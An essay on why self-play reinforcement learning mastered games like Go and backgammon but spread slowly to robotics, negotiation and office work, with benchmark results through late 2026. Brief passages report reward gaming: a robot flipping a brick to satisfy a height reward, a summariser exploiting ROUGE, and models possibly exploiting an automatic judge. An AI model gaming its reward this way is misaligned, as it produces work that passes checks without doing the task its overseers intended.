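# Why self-play succeeded in games and spread slowly elsewhere: algorithms, hardware or simulation

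## Self-play and what board games supply

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error. A program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to make actions that lead to reward more likely. Its policy is the learned rule that maps what it observes to what it does. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, such as one game. Self-play is RL in which the learner's opponents or partners are copies or earlier versions of itself, so a program can practise for millions of games without a human opponent.

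Researchers have tried self-play since the 1950s, when Arthur Samuel wrote a checkers program that played against itself. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM brought a self-taught backgammon program close to the level of the world's best players. AlphaGo, a program from the London laboratory DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016, and a year later its successor AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) credits self-play with strategies beyond human expertise in poker and video games as well. For years, little comparable progress followed outside games. By late 2026, AI has advanced very fast in mathematics and programming, but not in physical manipulation or much open-ended work.

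RL is hard because the reward often arrives late. In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, Tesauro (1995) described this problem of "temporal credit assignment": a player who loses after sixty moves has to work out which moves were to blame. Supervised learning avoids the problem but needs a teacher to supply the right output for every input. RL makes up for its limited feedback with so much repetition that it needs software. A simulator computes what happens after each action, so that practice need not take place in the world. A verifier automatically checks whether an outcome is correct, as a proof checker or a test suite for a computer program does. The rules of Go, written as code, do both jobs: they produce the next position after any legal move and determine who has won.

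Developers first train large language models on a large store of human-made data, a stage called pretraining, and then apply RL. Where a verifier exists, it can supply the reward. This is called RL on checkable answers, or RL with verifiable rewards, and it usually involves no opponent.

### The AlphaZero loop

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, built AlphaZero around a single neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters (*θ*). The network takes a board position *s* and returns two outputs. One is a list of probabilities, **p**, with an entry for each possible move. The other is a number *v* between −1 and +1, an estimate of how the game will end. The parameters start out random, so at first both outputs are worthless. Training then runs in a loop:

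1. **Search.** Before each move the program runs 800 simulations from the current position. Each simulation follows one line of moves and replies, and favours moves that the network rates as probable, that have led to high values so far, and that earlier simulations have rarely visited. When the line reaches a new position the network evaluates it, and the result goes into the running average for every move that led there. This procedure is Monte Carlo tree search.
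2. **Play.** The number of visits to each move gives a second list of probabilities, **π**. The program draws its move from that list, then does the same for the other side, until the game ends. The rules give the outcome *z*: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win.
3. **Training.** For positions from these games, the program adjusts *θ* so that *v* moves closer to the actual outcome and **p** moves closer to the search result **π**.
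4. **Repetition.** The updated network plays the next games, on both sides.

In symbols, step 3 minimises the loss

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The first term penalises errors in predicting the game's result. The second penalises differences between the network's move preferences before the search and those the search produced. The third, weighted by a constant *c*, penalises large parameter values.

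Most of the improvement comes through the second term. Because **π** comes from looking ahead, it is usually a better guide to the position than **p**. Training therefore builds the benefit of 800 simulations into the network's first guess, and the next search starts from that better guess and wastes less effort on bad moves. This also eases the credit-assignment problem, since every position has its own target and the learner does not depend on a single result at the end of the game. Ordinary RL for language models has no such targets. The notes to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, an episode in which Jang rebuilds AlphaGo with modern tools, describe a plain learning method that must work out which of more than 100,000 tokens (fragments of text) in one attempt made the difference.

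In 100-game matches with one minute per move, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72 against the chess program Stockfish, and won 90 and lost 8 against the shogi program Elmo. In Go, it won 60 games and lost 40 against a version of its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, that had trained for three days. AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game but kept nearly all the settings the same.

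AlphaZero also trained on 44 million games of chess and 21 million of Go, using thousands of specialised chips. A person playing ten games of Go a day would need more than 5,700 years to play 21 million. AlphaZero had poor sample efficiency, meaning that it needed a lot of experience to reach a given level of skill. Andrey Kurenkov (2018), in The Gradient's *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw*, read DeepMind's chart of AlphaGo Zero's progress as evidence that the program took a full day, and thousands of human lifetimes' worth of games, to reach a rating that even the weakest human player attains easily.

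Silver and colleagues describe AlphaZero as having no knowledge of the games beyond their rules. That is fair compared with Stockfish, which relies on decades of hand-tuned chess knowledge. But having the rules is a large advantage, because the program uses them inside every simulation to compute the position after each move, recognise the end of the game and score it. If a game of Go lasts 200 moves (a round assumption, not a figure from the paper), 21 million games with 800 simulations a move come to more than three trillion simulated lines of play, all of which followed the rules correctly. DeepMind's later program MuZero searched with a learned model instead of the written rules, though it too practised inside real games.

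### Why the practice stays useful

A fixed opponent teaches a learner little when one is much stronger than the other. A beginner loses every game against a champion, and a learner that has outgrown a weak opponent wins every game. In both cases the reward never varies, so it carries no information about which moves were better. When the learner plays a copy of itself, the two sides are equally strong at every stage, so results stay close to even and depend on small differences between one choice and another.

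The computer scientists Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair noted in *Why did TD-Gammon Work?* (1996) that nobody could find a good set of several thousand parameters by picking numbers at random. Finding a set slightly better than the current one is far easier, and self-play turns the impossible task into "a continuous stream of questions, each one dependent on the previous answer". The exercises get harder automatically as the learner improves, whereas in most other kinds of training somebody has to find harder ones.

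Self-play can stop producing improvement, however. Pollack and Blair warned of a "mediocre stable state", in which two copies keep drawing with each other or take turns throwing games, and so appear to compete while neither learns anything. They thought deterministic games such as chess were especially prone to this, because without dice two identical players may keep visiting the same few positions. AlphaZero's designers guarded against that by adding randomness to training. The program picks moves in proportion to their visit counts instead of always choosing the most-visited move, and random noise is added to the search at its starting position.

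Self-play can also go in circles. In rock-paper-scissors, each strategy beats one rival and loses to another, so a learner that always beats its latest version may cycle through strategies without getting better. AlphaGo Zero had a partial safeguard, since a new network had to win 55% of its games against the current best network before replacing it as the source of training games. AlphaZero dropped this test and always used the latest network, yet it still improved in all three games. Theory offers some protection against cycling in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, but most of that protection doesn't apply outside that class.

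### What Go supplies free of charge

Kurenkov argued that Go, despite its reputation for difficulty, belongs to the simplest category of AI problems, and called it perhaps "the hardest easy problem". The game involves no chance, its moves are discrete, and its rules are complete. The board doesn't change while a player thinks, and both players see all of it. Each game ends with an indisputable score, and a computer can simulate it with little computation. (Kurenkov also lists Go as "single-agent", an odd label for a two-player game, although self-play does let one program play both sides.) In his account, Go is hard only because so many moves are available at each turn.

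Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, uses a shorter list to choose problems. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2024) asked for a massive space of combinations to search, a clear objective to optimise, and "either lots of data and/or an accurate and efficient simulator". Two years later, in a conversation with James Manyika, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he broadened the last item to include a simulator that a program could learn.

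A problem can pass Hassabis's test with data and no simulator, but self-play requires a simulator. AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, qualified through data. It learned from some 170,000 structures that experimental biologists had already determined, without any self-play.

Much of what board games provide is missing when, for example, a warehouse robot picks goods out of bins or a negotiator has to agree a supply contract.

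| What Go supplies | Warehouse robot | Negotiator |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, known rules | No: friction, weight and the give of a plastic bag differ from item to item | Only in part: the law is on paper, people's reactions are not |
| A full view of the situation | No: items hide other items | No: the other side keeps its limits private |
| Discrete moves | No: the arm moves continuously | Only in part: words are discrete, but no list of possible offers exists |
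| A fast, exact simulator | No: software only approximates contact between objects | No: nobody has an exact model of the other party |
| Short episodes | Yes: a pick takes seconds | No: talks can last for months |
| A clear score | Mostly: the right item, undamaged, in the right box | No: the worth of a deal may emerge years later |

The robot's biggest obstacle is the lack of a simulator. AlphaZero can run its 800 simulations for a Go move in a fifth of a second. If a robot arm had to physically try 800 grasps at ten seconds each, one decision would take more than two hours, and a worker would have to put every object back in exactly the same place between attempts. Predicting the results from camera images instead is also hard. *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World (2018)* points out that video-prediction systems of the time struggled beyond a few frames, whereas a robot that planned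 as AlphaZero does would need to weigh every possible future for hundreds of frames. The essay proposes a more abstract model, since a robot looking for the way out of a building does not need to predict the colour of the bathroom tiles. Such a model helps less with a grasp, where the outcome may depend on a few millimetres.

Negotiation poses a different problem. Two copies of a bargaining program can exchange offers as fast as two copies of AlphaZero exchange moves, and a computer can simulate the exchange perfectly. But it can't simulate the people the program will face, such as a purchasing manager who has a quarterly target and holds a grudge, so the copies learn to bargain only with each other. And since both sides may gain from a deal, the program also lacks the protection that zero-sum games provide against unfamiliar opponents.

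Not every item on the list is necessary, though. Backgammon has dice. In poker, as Zhang and colleagues explain, players cannot see their opponents' private cards and must reason about probabilities and bluffs. The team video game Dota 2 lacks most of the properties that make Go easy, by Kurenkov's own count, but an OpenAI program trained purely by self-play beat a team of human players at it in 2018. The only items all these games share are a simulator that takes little compute and is exactly right, because the simulated game is the game itself, and a score that nobody disputes. A warehouse robot has a mostly undisputed score but no such simulator, and the negotiator has neither.

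Soon after AlphaZero appeared, Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Quanta Magazine (2018), "Games are a very, very unusual thing." Eight years later, Hassabis says of his three criteria that "a lot of problems fit that description". The two views are largely compatible, because many scientific problems can meet the criteria while most jobs do not.

### Backgammon and the first form of the dispute

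The argument over whether the game or the learning method deserves the credit began with TD-Gammon, Tesauro's backgammon program, long before AlphaZero.

TD-Gammon was a small neural network that took a board position and estimated the outcome. To move, it scored every position it could legally reach and chose the best, for both sides. Its learning method was temporal-difference learning, which attacks the credit-assignment puzzle by comparing successive predictions. If the network's estimate jumps from one move to the next, the earlier estimate was probably wrong, and the method corrects it towards the later one. Tesauro gives the change in the network's weights *w* after step *t* as

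*w*ₜ₊₁ − *w*ₜ = *α* (*Y*ₜ₊₁ − *Y*ₜ) Σₖ *λ*ᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇*Y*ₖ

where *Y*ₜ is the prediction at step *t*, *α* sets the size of the correction, and the sum runs over all the steps so far. The gradient ∇*Y*ₖ shows how each weight affected the prediction at step *k*. The factor *λ*, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly the correction reaches back to earlier positions. At the end of the game the true result takes the place of the next prediction.

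TD-Gammon's network started with random weights, and its early games lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in games between people. But after 200,000 games, a version given only the raw board position played as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games. Adding Neurogammon's hand-made features to the input then made TD-Gammon much stronger. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point, and leading players changed their opening moves after studying the program's analysis. Version 2.1 therefore relied partly on human knowledge, which later retellings tend to omit.

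In 1996, Pollack and Blair opened their paper by observing that TD-Gammon had led to no comparable breakthrough in other applications, or even in other games. They suspected that TD-Gammon had succeeded mostly because of backgammon itself, and they tested the idea by discarding the program's learning method.

Their player was a network of 3,980 weights, all zero at the start. In each generation they made a mutant by adding random noise to the weights, then played it against the current champion in a few games. If the mutant won enough of them, they shifted the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the mutant's. This is simple hill-climbing, which doesn't compare predictions or follow a gradient. Two refinements guarded against mutants that won by luck. Games came in pairs with the same dice rolls and the order of play reversed, and the wins required rose from three in four games to five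 in six and finally seven in eight.

After 100,000 generations, the champion won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a strong public benchmark program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. The best players won about 45%. Pollack and Blair judged this roughly equal to Tesauro's 1992 results and concluded that his learning method had been "non-essential".

To find the reason, they took champions from generations 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, generated 1,000 random variants at each of 11 distances from each champion, and had every variant play eight games against its champion. Nearby variants beat the later champions more often, even though those champions were better players, because close variants of a good player make mostly the same good moves and can exploit its few remaining mistakes. They thought backgammon also makes it hard for two copies of a player to settle into games that test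 neither of them, since a roll of the dice can reverse a game almost until the end and draws are impossible.

Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, replied to the journal version of Pollack and Blair's paper with results from his 1992 networks, which each played 10,000 games against Pubeval. The network with the same number of hidden units as theirs won nearly 56%, and a larger one won 60%. He estimated that the gap between 56% and their 40 to 45% corresponds to 400 to 550 rating points, about the difference between an average player and a world-class one. When he repeated their experiment, hill-climbing stalled at 41%. The network's weights had stayed so small that it could only add up simple features, such as the value of holding a given point, and could not learn that the value depends on where the other pieces stand. He wrote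 that strong conclusions about why TD-Gammon worked were unwarranted.

Tesauro's argument about equal strength is the more convincing one, and his measurement refutes the claim that the learning method was non-essential. But Pollack and Blair's result is still important. Starting from nothing, a method that hardly anyone would call a learning algorithm won 40% of its games against a strong program, and it is hard to credit that to anything except self-play and the game. Tesauro had also written in 1995 that simple additive judgements already play backgammon better than a typical human beginner, and that he expected no such easy start in chess or Go.

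Neither side could hold the method fixed and change the game. AlphaZero did not do this either. It mastered the deterministic games that had looked unpromising in the 1990s, but it used a different algorithm and far more computation, so we cannot tell from its success alone how much each contributed. It also did not address a factor that Tesauro had raised at the end of his 1995 article. In robot control or financial trading, he wrote, a learner may lose the advantage of "being able to simulate the entire environment", and in trading it may have only a fixed set of historical prices to learn from. He advised starting with tasks such as route planning, where a simulator can cover nearly everything that matters.

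There are three explanations for the slow spread of self-play. The first is that the algorithms learned too little from each episode, and relied too heavily on the peculiarities of games, to work elsewhere. The second is that the algorithms were good enough but the hardware was not, because nobody could afford the compute (the amount of calculation used) to run them at the scale that harder problems require. The third is that simulation was too difficult outside games, where nobody had software that computed the consequences of actions accurately and quickly enough for a program to practise in.

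## Where progress outside games is fast and where it is slow

All three explanations assume that little progress followed outside games. That was roughly true in 2018, but at the end of 2026 it is true mainly of physical work. Even in paid freelance work, progress has begun to pick up within the past year.

### The complaint in 2018

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) is about reinforcement learning (RL) that uses neural networks. When people asked Alex Irpan whether RL could solve their problem, he told them it couldn't, and he thought this answer was right at least 70% of the time. He worked on robots at Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, and believed that deep RL could eventually succeed.

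Irpan's first complaint was about sample efficiency. Rainbow DQN, then one of the best methods for Atari video games, needed about 18 million frames, or 83 hours of play, to reach human level on the median game. An earlier method had needed 70 million frames, but most people pick up these games within minutes. A program can get that much practice in a video game, but Irpan wrote that it can't in most real settings.

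The reward caused trouble too, because it had to capture exactly what the designer wanted. One program was supposed to lift a red Lego brick and stack it on a blue one, and was rewarded for the height of the red brick's bottom face. It learned to tip the brick over instead of lifting it. The software company Salesforce trained a model to summarise news articles by rewarding it for a high score on ROUGE, an automatic measure of summary quality. The model scored higher than any other the company tried, but it wrote fragments of sentences, so the company used a different one.

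Results were also unreliable. When Irpan trained a program to balance a pendulum, one of the simplest control problems, seven out of ten runs worked, even though the runs differed only in their starting random numbers. Skills learned against one opponent often failed against another. In one experiment, two programs learned laser tag by playing each other, but performed badly when researchers paired them with opponents from a separate run of the same training. Irpan looked for commercial products that relied on deep RL and found two, both at Google. One reduced the power consumption of data centres, and the other helped design image-recognition systems.

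Kurenkov made a similar criticism in The Gradient at the time, comparing RL to learning a board game from a friend who explains the legal moves but not the aim or the scoring, so the learner has to lose thousands of times to work them out.

Irpan also listed what the successes had in common: almost unlimited experience, a simplified version of the problem, a chance to use self-play, and a reward that the program could learn from but not cheat. He didn't think any of these was strictly necessary. Two years later Tessler replied in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that new methods had dealt with most of the problems Irpan described, including inefficient use of experience and failures in unfamiliar settings. But these were advances in research methods, and Irpan had also complained about the lack of products. He had ended his essay by saying he would give the next person who asked the same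 answer, but would also tell them to ask again in a few years.

### Mathematics, programming and puzzles

FrontierMath is the research organisation Epoch AI's collection of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, a 2025 model, solved 13% of the Tier 4 problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% early in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, reports 98% for a later flagship model, but on a corrected second version of the problem set, so part of the rise may come from the corrections.

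OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, which is an obvious reason for suspicion. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved only 25% of the problems that OpenAI could see, and 55% of those that Epoch had held back. Leaked answers would have produced the opposite pattern, although with so few problems the difference may be chance. (Epoch's comparison covers GPT-5.4 Pro, not Astra.)

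OpenAI also credits Astra with helping to solve long-standing open problems. By late 2026, someone had claimed a machine-checkable proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz mentioned in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

One common measure of progress in programming is the length of task a model can handle. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, estimates how long each task in its collection takes a skilled person, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model evaluated in March 2026. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

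The method has other limits. A model that fails half the time still needs somebody to check its work. The method also assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI, which may be false outside programming. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to apply the same analysis to freelance projects. Success rates did not fall as projects got longer, and if anything rose slightly. Models took minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or test a real-time game by playing it, both of which a skilled professional does quickly.

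Some evidence suggests that the gains in programming carry over to real work. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports a METR estimate from November 2026 that AI was speeding up AI research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate covers only one company, whose staff know the tools unusually well.

Progress has been fastest on interactive puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small game-like environments that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best frontier models scored below 1%. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for Astra, each from a different harness, the software that connects the model to the puzzles. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward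 only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work. The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, while the 37-point gap shows how much skill at these puzzles depends on memory.

On 96% of levels, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person tested. It worked out the rules of an unfamiliar environment, wrote them down as logical statements in a shorthand of its own, and planned from those. This took far less practice than the 83 hours of Atari play that Irpan cited for Rainbow DQN. But Rainbow DQN began with random parameters, whereas Astra had been through an enormous amount of pretraining and RL before its first puzzle.

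### Freelance projects and office work

A year earlier, AI progress on freelance work would clearly have counted as slow. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on 240 projects from the freelance market, in 23 fields that include architecture, data analysis and video animation. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, worth over $140,000. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well.

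When the index appeared in October 2025, the best AI model completed 2.5% of the freelance jobs in it. The best rate was 15.8% in July 2026 and had reached 41.3% by 10 November, the latter according to *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026), a Dutch news report by Welingelichte Kringen. The 41.3% came from a single model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and the next best completed only 21.3%.

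Some of the increase also comes from better test conditions. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety gave each model up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $50 or $150. It also added a second AI agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would, and found that this improved the results.

The tasks AI does best on the index include making sound effects, logos, advertisements and reports, and finding and organising data. It has most trouble when many files must be consistent with one another, as in a 3D model of a house that must be right from every side. Programming projects also often fail, which is surprising given the task-length figures. A plausible reason is that client briefs are less fully specified than coding tests.

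Grading all this is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge, an AI agent that opens both sets of files and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The Center adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators on older models. On two newer ones it was far too generous:

| Model | Human evaluators | Automatic judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

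In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to catch this, and current agents are weak at that kind of computer use. A developer who used such a judge as the reward would risk repeating Salesforce's experience with ROUGE. The judge did rank the models in roughly the right order, so it could still provide a useful training signal, although models could learn to exploit it.

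OSWorld 2.0 tests computer use with 108 tasks in desktop and web applications. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Epoch AI distinguishes the partial score, which is the average fraction of checkpoints an agent passes, from full completion, which requires passing every checkpoint in a task. The two scores can differ widely. If a task had 20 checkpoints and an agent had an independent 95% chance of passing each, its partial score would average 95%, but it would complete the whole task only 36% of the time.

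In mid-2026 Claude Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8% and completed 20.6% of the tasks. It and its rivals handled menus and buttons well enough, but they lost track of constraints and missed information that arrived halfway through. Snorkel AI's *Computer Use* reports that agents fully complete almost none of the longest tasks, however many steps they are allowed. Agents do much better on short tasks. The leading system scored 90.2% on the verified version of the original OSWorld benchmark, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026).

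OpenAI's figure of 72.6% for Astra on OSWorld 2.0 is a partial score, so it isn't comparable with the 20.6% rate for full completion. When Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) appeared in September, the official leaderboard had not changed since 25 June. Models released since then have probably raised the full-completion rate, but the mid-2026 figure is too old to show by how much.

Epoch has also tried AI on its own staff's work. In February 2026, one of its researchers tried to automate his job, and the models failed every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that by October the best models met 65% of the grading criteria on a collection of tasks that included graphic design and planning research projects. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two newest, and none met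 the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. AI seems to be improving quickly at this work, but from a low base.

### Robots and laboratories

Progress in household and factory manipulation is harder to track because the public evidence is much weaker. Anthropic claims that Fable 5.2 controls physical robots far better than its earlier models did, even on tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for. The company's statement, quoted in thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, describes a video in which robots solve a puzzle cube, unscrew a bottle cap and draw a picture. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 beat most systems built specifically to control robots.

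A general model's ability to do this at all is remarkable, and it suggests that some of what the model learns from human data carries over to moving a robot's arms. But a video shows only that a robot succeeded at least once, and RoboDojo shows success only in software. Neither shows how often a robot would clear a stranger's kitchen table or pack mixed goods through a full shift without breaking anything. Other physical skills have advanced further, notably driving and drone racing, for which engineers built good simulators.

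In laboratory biology, there is a similar divide between planning and doing. Anthropic gave participants 16 hours to plan biological projects with Claude Mythos 5.2, the same model as Fable 5.2 but with looser safeguards. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for plans made with Claude Opus 5.5. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model was poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

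None of the participants had to carry out the plan. Making a protocol work also takes steady hands, clean equipment and the ability to notice when a culture looks wrong. The only randomised trial of AI help for novices doing laboratory bench work, by Hong and colleagues (2026, a different Hong), used models from mid-2025, so it can't show how much current models would help.

Even enthusiastic accounts of the newest models leave out physical work. Ethan Mollick concluded in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing) that Fable 5.2 "almost" matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He added that this standard excludes the physical world, dealings with other people, and most jobs, where using a computer is only one task among many.

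### Scores, reliable use and learning without human data

"Progress" in these domains can mean higher benchmark scores, work that people can rely on, or learning without human data. A domain can advance in one sense but hardly at all in another.

Benchmark scores tend to overstate how useful AI is. Hong and colleagues at Epoch give several reasons: designers often set a test's difficulty by what earlier AI could do rather than what people can do, they prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and companies sometimes train their models to do well on the test. Even tests built from paid work have this problem to some extent. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on these tests to go along with real usefulness, but consider the tasks too self-contained for high scores to mean that AI could do the whole job.

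The preference for easy grading matters especially here because developers can use a program that checks answers both to train a model and to measure its improvement. Fields without such a check may look slower than they are because their progress is harder to measure. The Remote Labor Index and Epoch's office tasks partly correct for this, since people grade the work, and AI has improved a great deal on both within a year.

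Reliability is a stricter standard. In one test, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five tries, according to OpenAI's own figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). That is compatible with an average accuracy of up to 91% on a single attempt. But an employer who can't tell which answers are wrong has to check them all, even if nine in ten are right. A more intelligent model can also be less useful in practice. Mowshowitz, writing in thezvi in December 2026, judged GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent but worse in many practical respects, and kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most of his work.

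AlphaZero became famous for learning without human data, but this kind of learning is least common in the domains where progress is fast. OpenAI attributes Astra to advances in pretraining, RL and alignment (making a model behave as intended), without saying how much each contributed. The model learns from an immense amount of human mathematics and code during pretraining, and RL on checkable answers then improves it further. It has no opponent that improves alongside it, so someone has to keep supplying suitable problems.

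Irpan anticipated this recipe in 2018, when he listed ways that RL might succeed. One was to use it only as a final step, after a faster method had done the early learning. His example was the first AlphaGo, which learned from human games before it trained against itself. Today's language models resemble that program more than they resemble AlphaZero, though DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof is closer to AlphaZero in its method. The language models' success in mathematics shows that RL can be powerful well beyond games. It does not show that self-play alone would have achieved the same results, so it can't simply be counted as a success for self-play.

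Whether a program can check the result explains only part of why AI advances faster in some fields than in others. It fits the fast progress in mathematics, programming and ARC-AGI-3. It accounts poorly for freelance work, where the best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year even though no automatic judge is trustworthy. It also doesn't explain the slow progress of the warehouse robot, whose task is short and has a mostly clear score. Now that progress outside games is no longer slow everywhere, the question is why mathematics, programming and puzzles advanced so fast, and freelance work after them, while a robot that can reliably handle unfamiliar objects is still so hard to build.

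## The case for algorithmic limits

Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who built the first superhuman programs for no-limit poker, doubts that self-play will carry over easily to other problems. In a 2025 Latent Space interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, he said many people expect self-play to come next for language models because the models have already taken two steps like AlphaGo's, pretraining on human data and reasoning at length before they answer. But Go is a two-player zero-sum game, and Brown argues that outside this class self-play can settle on behaviour nobody wants.

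Other researchers attribute the slow spread to general weaknesses in how the programs learn. Reinforcement learning programs learn very little from each attempt, and during long training a neural network can gradually lose its ability to learn anything new.

### The guarantee in two-player zero-sum games

A Nash equilibrium, as Zhang and colleagues define it, is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player zero-sum game, let *u*(*x*, *y*) be the first player's average payoff when the first player uses strategy *x* and the second uses *y*. Either strategy may involve random choices. The minimax theorem states that

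max*ₓ* min*ᵧ* *u*(*x*, *y*) = min*ᵧ* max*ₓ* *u*(*x*, *y*) = *v*

The left side is the most the first player can guarantee against an opponent who always finds the best reply. The right side is the lowest payoff the second player can hold the first player to. Because the two are equal, an equilibrium strategy guarantees *v* against any opponent. If the game favours neither side, *v* is zero, and a player who follows the strategy can't lose on average.

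Drabent notes in *Beyond Zero-Sum* that all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game have the same value and that their strategies are interchangeable. If one laboratory's program learns the first player's strategy from one equilibrium, and another laboratory's program learns the second player's strategy from a different one, the two strategies still form an equilibrium, even if the programs have never played each other.

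Self-play can find these strategies through a property called no regret. A player's regret is the extra payoff it would have earned by using the best single strategy in hindsight, and a no-regret learner is one whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Suppose two such learners have played long enough for each one's average regret to be at most *ε*. Write *x̄* and *ȳ* for their average strategies, and *ū* for the first player's average payoff so far. Then

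max*ₓ* *u*(*x*, *ȳ*) − *ε* ≤ *ū* ≤ min*ᵧ* *u*(*x̄*, *y*) + *ε*

The left inequality holds because the first player has little regret, and the right one because the second player has little regret. Together they show that the best reply to *ȳ* earns at most 2*ε* more than *x̄* earns against its worst opponent, so the average strategies are within 2*ε* of an equilibrium. The proof works only because one player's gain is the other's loss, which lets *ū* describe both players. If each player has a separate payoff, the middle of the chain contains two different numbers and the proof fails.

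Brown says that programs in self-play are "guaranteed" to converge to the minimax strategy, but the theorem covers only the average strategy of idealised learners, whose current strategies may cycle indefinitely. No one has proved that a large neural network trained like AlphaZero meets the theorem's no-regret condition. In games that are not zero-sum, even the average strategy can fail to settle. *Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning* (DiGiovanni and Zell, 2021) gives the example of fictitious play, in which each player makes the best reply to the opponent's average past behaviour.

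An unbeatable strategy is not always the most useful one. Brown's poker programs beat everybody, but they won less from weak players than a human expert would, because they never adjusted to exploit an opponent who folded too often.

### A game with two right answers

Two drivers approach each other on a narrow road. If both keep left or both keep right, each gets 1 point. If they choose different sides, they crash and each loses 10.

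Suppose a program learns this game by playing against a copy of itself. If the copy keeps left with probability *p*, keeping left earns *p* − 10(1 − *p*) on average and keeping right earns (1 − *p*) − 10*p*. Left is better whenever *p* is above one half. A run that starts at 51% left therefore drifts to 100% left, while one that starts at 49% drifts to 100% right. Each run ends with a perfect score of 1 point per meeting, but a program from the first run crashes every time it meets one from the second.

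The simulator in this example is perfect, and more compute would only make each program choose its side more consistently. Each program has reached an equilibrium, and nothing in the rules makes one equilibrium better than the other.

Self-play can also settle on an equilibrium that is worse for everybody. DiGiovanni and Zell illustrate this with the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit each on their own. If both hunt rabbits, neither can gain by going after the stag alone, so they may stay with rabbits even though the stag would give both more.

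### Cooperation in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They can give a limited number of hints about colours and numbers to help one another play cards in order, and the maximum score is 25 points. Experienced players agree on conventions, so that a hint can also mean "play this card now".

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), Hu, Lerer and colleagues trained 12 programs with SAD, the leading reinforcement learning method for Hanabi at the time, using four network designs and three random starting points for each. The programs averaged 23.97 points with the partners they had trained with, but only 2.52 when paired with programs from different runs, a test called cross-play. In one mismatched pair, a program hinted at the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play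 your second card".

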